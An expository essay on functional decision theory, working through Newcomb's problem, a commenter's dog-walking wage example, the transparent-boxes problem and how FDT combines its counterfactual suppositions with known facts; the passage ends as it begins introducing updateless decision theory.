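# How functional decision theory combines "what if this function returned A" with known facts about the world

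## What functional decision theory asks an agent to imagine

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and Levinstein and Soares defended it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Both papers present FDT as a rival to two older theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Philosophers have argued over those two for decades, often using odd cases in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice, and Sjölander still finds no consensus on which of them is right in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026).

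### Expected utility and the word "if"

An agent who follows any of the three theories maximises expected utility. For each option, she lists the outcomes that might follow, multiplies each outcome's utility (a number for how much she wants it) by its probability, and adds up the results. She then takes the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares measure utility in dollars.

This recipe uses the probability of an outcome *if she takes the option*, but that "if" can be read in more than one way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's description, the agent starts from her picture of the world and, for each option, makes a modified copy showing how things might look if she took that option. They call this copy her hypothetical for the option. She works out the expected utility inside each hypothetical and takes the option whose hypothetical has the highest. She need not believe any of the hypotheticals,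 which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to notes on scratch paper. EDT, CDT and FDT differ mainly in which fact the agent changes first when making the copy, and which other facts she lets change along with it.

To imagine taking an option, an evidential decision theorist conditions on it. She treats "I took this option" as news and revises every probability it bears on, as she would if she had really learned it. A causal decision theorist instead intervenes, setting his act to the option he is considering and changing only what that act would cause.

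*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) uses a watch to show how much conditioning on a fact can differ from supposing that you bring it about. Suppose you have no idea how rich you are. If you learn that you own a Rolex and not a Timex, you should think it likelier that you are rich, since the people who buy Rolexes are mostly rich. But buying a Rolex would make you poorer, since it costs a lot more than a Timex. So, from the same starting beliefs, the probability that you are rich goes up when you condition on owning a Rolex and goes down when you suppose that you buy one.

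Causal decision theorists object that under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an action by what it would be evidence for, when a person who is choosing wants to know what the action would change. Yudkowsky and Soares agree on this point, and give the example of an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we should guess that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if we ask what would have happened had she taken the $1 instead of the $100, the answer is that she would have been $99 worse off.

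Sjölander gives a simple procedure for intervening on a variable. One first writes the world as a list of equations, each of which fixes the value of one variable from the values of its causes. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation, substitutes the chosen value wherever that variable appears in the other equations, and recomputes. It follows that anything not causally downstream keeps its value, and that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this way of modelling causes, writes the operation as *do*, so do(ACT = a) means "set the act to a and let the effects follow". One can also draw the equations as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, where intervening means fixing one node and following the arrows out of it.

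### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for comparing the theories is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time about choices like this one has already predicted what she will do. If the predictor expected her to take only box B, it put the million in box B. Otherwise, it left box B empty. The predictor has since gone away.

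Yudkowsky and Soares follow three agents through the problem: Eve, who uses EDT, Carl, who uses CDT, and Fiona, who uses FDT.

Eve conditions on her act. Taking one box would be excellent evidence that the predictor had foreseen it, so in her one-box hypothetical box B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for Eve, but the lower figure follows from their own probabilities.) In her two-box hypothetical, box B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes one box.

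Carl intervenes on his act. His act can't change what is in box B, so the probability p that it is full is the same in both of his hypotheticals. If he takes one box, he expects p × $1,000,000. If he takes both, he expects p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is, so he takes both. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this, and Carl will most likely go home with $1,000. Causal decision theorists know this, and usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people and that Carl did the best he could with the boxes in front of him. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a choice regardless of the method used to make it, and that anyone who predictably takes one box can have the million.

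Fiona also intervenes, but on the output of her decision function, which comes before her action. She thinks of her deliberation as computing this mathematical function, which takes in beliefs and observations and returns an action. In her one-box hypothetical, the function returns "one box". Her hand then takes one box, and the predictor's forecast changes to match because it came from an accurate model of the same function. Box B is full with probability 0.99, so she expects $990,000. In her two-box hypothetical, the function returns "two boxes", the box is full with probability 0.01, and she expects $11,000. She therefore takes one box. With the same prizes, "one box" is the better output whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

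Fiona thinks the forecast and her choice both depend on the output of one function, and that it would be foolish to imagine the function returning one answer in her head and another in an accurate model of it. She does not suppose that a signal travels back in time to the predictor.

### Which correlations count

Fiona's totals match Eve's exactly, so this case alone doesn't distinguish FDT from EDT. But the two agents have different reasons for letting the contents of box B change, and those reasons lead to different choices in other cases.

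Fiona's reason is subjunctive dependence. Physical events subjunctively depend on a function when they result from something that computes it, so if the function had a different output, the events would be different too. Fiona's movements subjunctively depend on her decision function, and so does the forecast of a predictor who has modelled it. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, but a mere statistical correlation does not count as subjunctive dependence.

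Fiona, who follows FDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, choose differently in the smoking lesion problem. In the problem's imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading of EDT, Eve refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Fiona smokes because she would enjoy it and the probability of cancer is the same in each of her hypotheticals, since the lesion does not compute her decision function. The problem is a poor test case in other respects, because it only works if the agent doesn't know her own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers stop using it.

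A predictor's good track record does not make its forecast depend on the agent's decision function either. *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the colour of the agent's eyes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her eyes would be blue and the forecast would be the same whatever her decision function returned.

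### The equation

Yudkowsky and Soares write each theory as a rule for choosing an action. The third line below, their equation (4), matters most for the later cases.

```
EDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a )
CDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )
FDT:  choose the a that maximises  E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )
```

V is the utility of the outcome, and E( V | … ) is its expected value given what follows the bar. ACT is the agent's physical act, and OBS is what she has observed. The letters in the third line need more explanation.

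P is the background model, the probability distribution on which the agent performs the intervention. For an FDT agent, it has to cover mathematics as well as events. For instance, it contains a variable for the contents of box B and another for the value of 6288 + 1048, which should have nearly all of its probability on 7336. It also contains a variable for the output of the agent's own decision function.

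G is the dependence graph, a diagram like Carl's except that its arrows stand for subjunctive dependence in general, not only causation. In Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from her decision function to her act and another runs from the function to the forecast, which in turn affects box B. Carl's diagram has no path from his act to the box. G is an input to equation (4), and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for finding it.

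The last letter, x, stands for what the agent has seen. She conditions on x in the first two lines. In the third, x appears only inside the brackets, as one of the function's inputs. This difference matters once she can see what the predictor did.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes the procedure as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Fiona supposes that her decision function, given this model, this graph and these observations, returned a. She changes whatever depends on that output in the graph, leaves everything else as the model has it, and works out how well things would go. She does this for every a open to her and returns the one with the highest score.

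The rule that defines FDT(P, G, x) also contains FDT(P, G, x) as a variable in Fiona's model. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the variable's letters to mark the difference. Fiona can set the variable to different values while she deliberates, and the action she finally takes is the result of the whole calculation. The equation looks circular, but she can have a variable that stands for the result without knowing it in advance. A 1938 theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build a structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

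In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that grew out of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz thinks they blur what the agent is supposing. They sometimes write as though FDT were about what would happen if *the agent took* one box. He thinks they should stick to the proposal he finds in their equation, in which the agent supposes that *FDT returns* "one box" for this problem. This supposes much more, because it covers every other agent who runs the same function on the same input, wherever and whenever they live.

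### Supposing the impossible

What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If Fiona's function returns "one box", it could no more have returned "two boxes" than 6288 + 1048 could have equaled 3159. Her two-box hypothetical is therefore a counterpossible, the philosophical term for a "what if" that supposes something impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, conditionals with impossible antecedents, the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Schwarz objects that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in FDT's defence that people manage this kind of reasoning all the time. For example, mathematicians think sensibly about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture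 were false, even though, for all they know, that supposition is contradictory.

In their equation, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty more than they solve it. They first write FDT with an operator that would make any logical sentence true and update everything else to fit. They do not know how to define such an operator, so they use a graph instead. Fiona then does not have to deduce anything from the impossible statement. She sets one node and follows the arrows, and she never reaches a contradiction because no arrow leads to one. This seems reasonable, but the graph must already specify what else would be different before she starts.

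### Facts the agent already knows

Eve and Carl each have a simple rule for which known facts to keep in a hypothetical. Eve conditions on each option, and conditioning never changes a probability of 1, so anything she is already certain of stays certain in every hypothetical. Carl keeps everything that his act does not cause, which in ordinary cases includes the whole past.

Fiona has no such simple rule, and this causes difficulty even in the plain version of Newcomb's problem. She knows that she uses FDT and that FDT agents take one box, so by the time she reaches for box B she is about 99% sure that it is full. That seems to give her a reason to take the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she could take both boxes only if her function had returned "two boxes", in which case box B would probably be empty. So when she considers taking both boxes, she sets aside her well-founded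 belief that box B is full and reasons as if it is probably empty.

This may not seem much to ask when the box is closed, but it is harder to accept if the box is open or the money has been in her purse for a year. Equation (4) gives the supposition, that the function returned a, and the model used to evaluate it, P together with G. It does not specify which of the things she remembers or can see belong in P at the start, or which of them should depend on the function in G. This leaves open which of the facts she already knows still hold in the hypothetical. In May 2020, a reader commenting on Schwarz's post as "D" objected that FDT never specifies how "what if this function returns A" combines with "facts about the real world".

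## Fred's wages: should he imagine less money in his wallet?

D illustrated the objection with an example posted under Schwarz's article on 15 May 2020. Alice asks Fred to walk her dog for $20. He walks the dog, and she pays him. A year later she says she wants $9 back. She can't take the money or harm him if he refuses, and Fred would rather keep it.

But Alice convinces him that she usually cheats people out of half their money, and that she paid him in full only because she was in a good mood. Her mood came from reading Yudkowsky and Soares's paper that day. She had learned that in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, FDT agents leave the extra $1,000 behind even when they can see the million. Fred follows FDT. Should he give her the $9?

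D thinks this is Newcomb's problem again, with $11 in one box and $9 in the other, and that the answer should be the same in both cases. D changed the story because the usual one seems rigged. In the usual story, a stranger offers an enormous gift, and people who are too greedy don't get it, as in the stories we hear as children. Fred, by contrast, earned his $20 under a contract and already has it in his wallet. D says the dog-walking doesn't change the logic of the problem but helps expose the fallacy.

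Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from a change of story, but in the opposite direction. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce this, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem equivalent to the one with transparent boxes, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that depend so heavily on the story. They want readers to leave the $1,000 in the box if they would pay the driver, while D wants readers to take it if they would keep the wages. If the story makes no difference, we have to give up one of these intuitions, but that doesn't tell us which.

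D mainly objects that FDT may not give Fred an answer. Fred is supposed to ask what the world would be like if his decision function returned "keep the money". In that world, Alice would presumably have been in a worse mood and paid him less. But he knows what she paid him, so D asks whether he should "hallucinate $11 in his pocket, instead of $20" when he considers keeping the $9.

The $11 is odd because D's comment suggests three different sums. If Alice usually withholds half, Fred should imagine that she paid him $10. In the comparison with the boxes, someone who takes both and finds the larger prize missing has $9. The $11 comes from the question about hallucinating, and is what Fred would have left after giving back $9 of his $20. Suppose Alice's mood tracked FDT perfectly, so that giving the money back leaves him with $11. He should give it back if he imagines having $9 or $10 after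 refusing, but he is indifferent if he imagines having $11.

### Schwarz's version

Schwarz at first didn't see how Fred's choice resembled Newcomb's problem, but a couple of hours later he posted a reconstruction that makes the resemblance much clearer. On Monday, before paying, Alice works out what FDT would have Fred do on Friday if she paid him $20 and then asked for $9 back. She concludes that FDT would have him return it, which amuses her so much that she happily pays him the $20. On Friday she asks for the $9. If she had concluded that FDT would have him keep the $9, she would have paid him only $10.

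D accepted this version but added that Alice's reason for responding to FDT doesn't matter, and that she doesn't need to know Fred follows it.

Neither of them worked out how reliable Alice would have to be, so the calculations below are not theirs. Let p be the probability that Alice reads FDT's answer correctly, whatever that answer is, and assume that she asks for money back only if she paid $20. Fred's two hypotheticals are then worth:

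```
"give it back":   p × $11 + (1 − p) × $10  =  10 + p dollars
"keep it":        p × $10 + (1 − p) × $20  =  20 − 10p dollars
```

On the first line, if Alice reads the answer correctly, she pays $20 and Fred later returns $9. If she misreads it, she pays $10 and never asks for anything. On the second line, she pays $10 if she reads the answer correctly and $20, which Fred keeps, if she misreads it. Giving the money back is better for Fred if 10 + p is greater than 20 − 10p, that is, if p exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909. Even if Alice never misreads the answer, giving the money back earns him only one dollar more.

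Now suppose Fred holds the $20 fixed, because he can see it. He ends up with $11 if he returns the money and $20 if he keeps it, so keeping it is $9 better. This is true for any p, because Alice's reading of FDT only affected the outcome through what she paid, which is held fixed here.

More generally, if somebody does the agent a favour worth g dollars when they expect her to pay c dollars for it afterwards, and the agent doesn't hold the favour fixed, she should pay when p exceeds g/(2g − c). Yudkowsky and Soares's hitchhiker pays $1,000 for a ride worth $1,000,000 to her, so a driver who is right slightly more than half the time is good enough. Fred pays $9 for a favour worth $10. This is why Alice has to be so reliable, and why D's loose figures matter:

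| What Fred imagines Alice paid him if FDT keeps the money | Advantage of giving it back if Alice is never wrong | Fred gives it back if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | $2 | 11/13, about 0.846 |
| $10 | $1 | 10/11, about 0.909 |
| $11 | none | 1, so never |

### Everything else Fred owns

These sums treat every dollar as equally valuable, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their examples. But most people care less about an extra dollar when they already have a lot of money. Economists often represent this with a logarithmic utility function, on which doubling your money adds the same utility whether you start with $10 or $10,000. If Fred values money this way, the total wealth he imagines having matters, as well as how much of it came from Alice.

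Suppose Fred owns nothing except what Alice paid him. If she reads FDT correctly, he ends up with $11 if he gives the money back and $10 if he keeps it. If she misreads it, he ends up with $10 if he gives the money back and $20 if he keeps it. He should therefore give it back if p × ln(11/10) is greater than (1 − p) × ln(20/10), which is true when p is above about 0.879.

If Fred also has $1,000 in savings, the four sums become $1,011, $1,010, $1,010 and $1,020. These are so close together that the logarithm makes almost no difference, and the threshold rises back to about 0.909. So if Alice is right 90% of the time, Fred should give the $9 back if he has no savings, but keep it if he has $1,000 saved.

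The savings stay the same in both hypotheticals because they don't depend on Alice's prediction, but anything that does depend on it has to change. So Fred has to go through everything he owns and ask whether he would still have it if Alice had paid him less, not just subtract $10 from what's in his wallet. If he spent the extra $10 on a book, he probably doesn't have the book in the hypothetical where she paid him $10.

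D also mentions a repeated version of the case, where this matters much more. Alice's full payment convinces Fred that she is trustworthy, and he goes on walking her dog for $20 a time all year. Suppose he walks it fifty more times and saves the $1,000, but would have quit and earned nothing else if she had underpaid him on the first day. His savings then do depend on her prediction. If FDT recommends keeping the money and Alice predicts this correctly, Fred has $10 to his name. He should therefore give back the $9 if she is right slightly more than half the time, on either way of measuring utility.

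In both of these cases Fred has $1,020 and Alice asks him for $9. At 90% reliability, he should keep the $9 if he earned his savings elsewhere and give it back if he earned them from her. He presumably remembers where he earned them, but he also has to estimate what he would have done with the year if he had never walked her dog. This is the kind of guess any decision theory requires about the future, except that it concerns a year that is already over.

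### When Alice read about a different problem

In Schwarz's version, Alice's payment depends on FDT's answer to Fred's own problem, whereas in D's original she was pleased by FDT's answer to the problem with transparent boxes. This difference matters for equation (4) because of what Fred is supposed to vary, though D didn't think it mattered.

Fred intervenes on the variable FDT(P, G, x), whose inputs describe his own situation, including the $20 and Alice's request. The answer that pleased Alice is a different variable, because it is what the same function returns for different inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scribe who writes down whatever a calculator displays, so the scribe's notes depend on the calculator's result. Alice's payment depends on FDT's answer about the boxes in much the same way. But this dependence gives Fred no reason to return the $9 unless changing FDT's answer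 about his wages would also change its answer about the boxes.

Schwarz had raised this problem in the post itself, before D came up with the Fred example. Suppose FDT answers two different problems, and an agent imagines that it had answered one of them differently. May she hold its answer to the other fixed? Schwarz points out that if she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because a different act is advantageous in another kind of problem.

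If Fred may hold the other answer fixed, he should keep his money. FDT agents would still leave the $1,000 in the transparent box, and Alice would still have been in a good mood and paid him $20. His choice is then between $20 and $11. If he may not hold it fixed, he has to imagine that a theory that let him keep his wages would also have recommended taking both boxes. Alice would have read about this and paid him $10, so the calculation is the same as for Schwarz's version.

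Yudkowsky and Soares don't answer the question in general, but one of their examples suggests that Fred may hold the other answer fixed. In their formal treatment of the smoking lesion, Fiona doesn't know whether she has the desires of someone with the lesion, so her graph has one variable for FDT's output given those desires and another for its output without them. When she sets one of these to "smoke", the probability that the other is "smoke" doesn't change. If Fred's graph is drawn the same way, it has no arrow from his answer about the wages to the answer about the boxes. So D's original case, unlike Schwarz's version, doesn't seem to commit Fred to returning anything.

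Interventions normally work this way, but it is less clear that this makes sense here. FDT uses the same rule for both problems, and someone who wonders what would happen if the rule favoured keeping the wages might naturally imagine a different rule. A rule that let Fred ignore why Alice paid him would probably also let him ignore why the predictor filled the box. They could instead imagine the same rule with a single anomalous result, which would imply nothing about the boxes. Equation (4) is compatible with either interpretation because it takes the graph as given.

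A similar difficulty arises when there is more than one function. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether other mathematical functions would have different outputs if the agent's did. In D's original case, Fred has this problem with just one function, because Alice read the function's answer to a question that he isn't facing.

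In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, another case where the money depends on what you would do in a different problem. The boxes are the same as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but a demon has decided what to put in the opaque one based on what she thinks you would do in the ordinary problem. If you would take one box there, she has left the opaque box empty, and if you would take both, she has put a million dollars in it. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, as Schwarz says in a comment. People who would take one box in the ordinary problem then get $1,000, and people who would take both get $1,001,000.

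We can't use Newcomb's Revenge to tell whether an FDT agent should hold her other answers fixed, because she should take both boxes either way. If her answer to Newcomb's problem stays the same, taking both is worth an extra $1,000. If it changes along with her present answer, taking both also means the opaque box is full. D's case is more useful because Fred's choice there depends on whether he holds his other answers fixed.

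Yudkowsky and Soares would probably call both cases unfair. They grant that someone can design a problem that punishes an agent for acting rationally in a different one, and claim only that FDT does best when the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz doesn't see why his demon is any less fair than Newcomb's predictor, since each rewards people for a disposition. D thinks Alice is fair too, because she treats Fred the same whatever theory he follows. But even if a case is unfair, that only affects whether it counts against FDT when we compare theories, and Fred still has to decide what to do with the $9.

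### FDT's answer or Fred's answer

D's remark that Alice need not know which theory Fred follows is also a problem for Schwarz's version. Alice asked what *FDT* would have Fred do, whereas an ordinary predictor would have asked what *Fred* would do.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), distinguishes two suppositions an agent might make. She might suppose that the particular function she actually uses had a different output, which is mathematically impossible. Or she might suppose that her decision algorithm, whichever one it is, had that output, which is possible because she could have used a different algorithm. Kocurek argues that the second supposition is usually the relevant one for human beings, who rarely know what algorithm they use. He thinks it arguably still gives FDT's defenders the answers they want in Newcomb's problem and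 the smoking lesion.

Whether Fred should keep the money depends on what he supposes. If he supposes that he used some other algorithm, which returned "keep it", then FDT itself would be unchanged. Alice would still have found that FDT returns "give back the $9", and she would still have paid him $20, so he should keep the money. He gets the answer that he should give it back only if he supposes that FDT itself had returned "keep it". Kocurek shows that, given some modest assumptions, the two suppositions are equivalent if the agent is certain that she would use the same function whatever it returned. Fred would have to be certain of this about FDT, and most people in his position are not.

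If Carl, our causal decision theorist, were in Fred's place, Alice would be just as amused by FDT, so she would pay him $20, and he would keep all of it. Fred ends up with $11. Following CDT seems to pay better here, even though Alice treats both men identically.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss something similar in a footnote. Imagine that somebody has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona will always lose this game, and Carl might win it. They think we should compare Fiona's result with Carl's result in a game where the punishment is for acting like a copy of *Carl*. By the same reasoning, Carl should face an Alice who asks what CDT recommends. She finds that CDT would have him keep the $9, so she pays him $10. Fred's $11 now looks slightly better. This seems like the right comparison if we want to know whether a disposition that other people can predict is good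 to have. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know a general way to convert problems like this, and it doesn't help Fred very much to know that Carl would have done worse with a different Alice.

### Is Fred hallucinating?

It is unfair to say that Fred "hallucinates", at least if that means he gets the facts wrong. If someone asked him how much Alice had paid him, he would say $20. He imagines the $10 only in one of his hypotheticals, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as tools, not beliefs. Everyone imagines false things when making decisions. Nobody would say that Carl hallucinates when he considers leaving a $100 bill on the ground and imagines being $100 poorer.

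But Carl imagines something he could bring about, whereas Fred imagines that he was paid less last Monday, which he knows is false and can't change. Fred also decides entirely by comparing his hypotheticals. Suppose that Alice never misreads FDT, and that another man really is deluded and believes $10 will vanish from his wallet if he refuses to give Alice her $9. Both men compare $11 with $10 and hand over the money. We could tell them apart by asking what they expect to find in their wallets, but not by watching what they do when Alice asks for the money.

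D could make the same objection without the word. We would still want to know why the imagined $10 should count in Fred's decision when the $20 he knows about does not. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who decide this way tend to end up with more money. In Schwarz's version, Fred does end up a dollar ahead when we compare his $11 with the $10 he would have had if FDT had recommended keeping the money.

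The next day D also questioned whether an FDT agent could form sensible beliefs. D considered an agent who uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning in which she starts with many hypotheses, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and throws out any that don't match her observations. Suppose she has watched a camera feed until it contains a gigabyte of random noise. Any hypothesis that correctly predicted all of this noise must be extremely complicated, so it must have started with a probability below 2 to the power of minus eight billion. Now consider the hypothesis that each bit of the feed is the result of an FDT calculation, much as the contents of Fred's wallet are supposed to be. D thinks this hypothesis wouldn't need to contain the noise, because the agent would proceed as if she had seen whatever the calculation returned. No observation could count against the hypothesis,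 and she would eventually believe it.

This would be a disaster, but it only happens if the agent tests her hypotheses against things she has only imagined. If she tests them against what the camera recorded, she can throw out any calculation that returns the wrong bits. A calculation that returns the right ones has to be about as complicated as the noise, so it has no advantage. In the same way, Fred can use the $20 in his wallet as evidence about what Alice did and still imagine $10 when he considers keeping it, as long as he never treats the $10 as evidence of anything. Equation (4) doesn't describe this step, because it starts from a background model P he has already formed.

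## Two full transparent boxes: is what the agent sees taken into account?

Fred had to imagine a smaller payment than the one he remembered. In the transparent boxes problem, which Alice had been reading about, the agent can see the fact that conflicts with what she has to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006. Box A holds $1,000, as before. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent now sees that both boxes are full and must decide whether to leave the $1,000.

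Carl and Eve take both boxes. Each of them conditions on box B being full, so it contains the million whether they imagine taking one box or both, and taking both is worth $1,001,000 against $1,000,000. (Eve can only make this comparison if she gives some probability to taking both.) A predictor who is right 99% of the time usually predicts this, so Carl and Eve usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000. Fiona also sees the million, but she leaves the $1,000 behind.

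### How Fiona uses the observation

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carl responds to an observation by conditioning on it, whereas Fiona responds by changing which variable she intervenes on. Her decision function takes observations as inputs, so it can return different actions for "full" and "empty", and her model has a separate variable for each output. When she sees a full box, she sets the variable FDT(P, G, full) to each option in turn and does not intervene on FDT(P, G, empty).

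Her dependence graph has these connections, where ACCURATE records whether the predictor gets it right this time:

```
FDT(P, G, full) and ACCURATE                        →  PREDICTION
PREDICTION                                          →  BOX B
PREDICTION, FDT(P, G, full) and FDT(P, G, empty)    →  ACT
ACT and BOX B                                       →  V
```

The third line is the unusual one. The prediction determines what is in box B, and therefore what Fiona sees and whether she acts on the output for "full" or the output for "empty".

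Suppose she sets FDT(P, G, full) to "one box". With probability 0.99, the predictor gets this right and fills box B, so she sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01, the predictor gets it wrong and leaves box B empty. What she does then is determined by the output for "empty", which she hasn't set. Let q be her probability that this output is "two boxes", in which case she gets $1,000.

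Now suppose she sets FDT(P, G, full) to "two boxes". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, and her hand again follows the output for "empty". Only if the predictor makes a mistake does she see a full box, take both and get $1,001,000. The totals are:

```
"one box":     0.99 × $1,000,000  +  0.01 × q × $1,000   =   990,000 + 10q dollars
"two boxes":   0.01 × $1,001,000  +  0.99 × q × $1,000   =   10,010 + 990q dollars
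```

(Yudkowsky and Soares's total for the second line begins "$110,00", apparently a misprint, since 0.01 × $1,001,000 is $10,010.) Whatever q is, "one box" is worth at least $990,000 and "two boxes" at most $11,000, so Fiona takes one box.

When Fiona supposes that her function returns "two boxes" for a full box, 99% of the probability goes to a case in which she sees an empty box instead, so she never takes two full boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In the reasoning they write for her, the predictor is certainly predicting the procedure she is running, but her body is only "(maybe)" carrying it out.

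### An extra term in the formula

Just before this arithmetic, Yudkowsky and Soares give the quantity Fiona is supposed to maximise. It contains the intervention on FDT(P, G, full) and also OBS = full, which does not appear in equation (4).

The extra term would reverse the result if it had the same meaning as in Carl's equation, where the agent intervenes and then conditions on what she has seen. If Fiona set the output to "one box" and conditioned on a full box, she would expect $1,000,000. If she set it to "two boxes", she would discard the 99% of cases in which she sees an empty box, leaving only those where the predictor made a mistake. Those cases are worth $1,001,000, so she would take both boxes for the same reason Carl does.

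The published arithmetic includes the cases with an empty box, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't have meant this. The term is probably a mistake. It would be harmless if it meant that Fiona *sets* OBS to "full". In her graph, the prediction, not OBS, determines which output her hand follows, and changing OBS would not change any payoff.

The same ambiguity appears in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020). Topper writes FDT's equation with x both as an input to the function and as information to the right of the conditioning bar. Yet Topper also says that variables the agent has already observed can change drastically in the agent's hypotheticals. They couldn't change if the agent conditioned on x last. Topper's description better fits an agent who first uses x to form her picture of the world, then intervenes in a way that overwrites parts of that picture.

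This order of steps gives different results again, because a full box is evidence about whether the predictor was right. Suppose Fiona was sure beforehand that she would take one box. When she sees a full box, she concludes that the predictor was right. She keeps this conclusion when she imagines returning "two boxes", so in that hypothetical the predictor correctly expects her to take both, and the box is empty. Now suppose she was sure beforehand that she would take both. When she sees a full box, she concludes that the predictor was wrong. She keeps this conclusion when she imagines returning "one box", so in that hypothetical the predictor wrongly expects her to take both, and the box is empty.

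| How Fiona treats the full box (with q = 1) | Value of "one box" | Value of "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't condition on it, as in equation (4) | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Intervenes, then conditions on it | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Conditions on it, then intervenes, having been sure she would take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Conditions on it, then intervenes, having been sure she would take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

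If she conditions first, she takes one box as long as she gave this at least about a 1% chance beforehand. So "combine the supposition with what you can see" is not yet specific enough to follow.

### Background model or observation input?

Equation (4), unchanged, can also give the opposite advice if Fiona builds her background model from the description "I am in a room with two full boxes." She then treats the contents of box B as fixed and draws no arrow into them. In this model, her function affects only what her hand does and, through that, how much she takes. Equation (4) therefore recommends taking both boxes, for $1,001,000.

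So the million gives her a reason to take both boxes only if she builds it into P as a fixed feature, not if she enters it as x. To fix it, she has to give "full" a probability of 1 in P and also leave out any path in the graph from her function to the box. If such a path remains, the intervention will recompute the contents despite that probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a rule for which facts go into x and which go into P. They allow that an agent's world-model may be a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far", but this remark covers all three theories. They say that an FDT agent responds to observations by switching variables. In the worked example, "full" goes into x, and everything else goes into P: the rules of the game, the predictor's record, and the $1,000 in box A. But Fiona learned all of this by observation too, and she can see the $1,000 through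 the same kind of glass. Fred also has to choose whether his $20 goes into x or P.

For most facts the choice doesn't change what the agent does, which may be why it is easy to overlook. Suppose Fiona sees rain, which she had thought 30% likely. She would pay $1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $10 to avoid getting wet. If she conditions on the rain, she is $9 better off taking the umbrella. If she instead sets her function's output for "rain", that output affects what she does only in the 30% of cases where it rains. Taking the umbrella is then better by 0.3 × $9, or $2.70, so she takes it either way.

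More generally, the value of responding to x with action a is:

```
Pr( she sees x )             ×  value of doing a in that case
 +  Pr( she doesn't see x )  ×  value of whatever happens then
```

With the umbrella, her response to rain doesn't affect either probability or what happens when it is dry. The first term shrinks by the same factor for every action, so the best action stays the best. With the boxes, the probability that she sees "full" is 0.99 if her response to "full" is to take only box B, and 0.01 if it is to take both. Taking both still gets her $1,000 more when box B is full, but box B is rarely full if that is her response.

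So Fiona does take what she sees into account. She uses it to identify which of her possible responses she is now choosing, and this is enough for her to leave the house with an umbrella. But she doesn't use it to rule out the cases in which she would have seen something else.

### Choosing a policy in advance

One possible rule for dividing facts between P and x is to put *every* observation into x. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed something like this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced what is now called updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI that knows its own source code and must choose an output string Y. All its memories and sensory data go into an input string X and nowhere else.

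McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version of a later form of the theory, in which the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Before it looks at any input, the agent works out the expected utility of each policy f:

```
EU(f)  =  sum over possible histories E of   M(f, E) × U(E)
```

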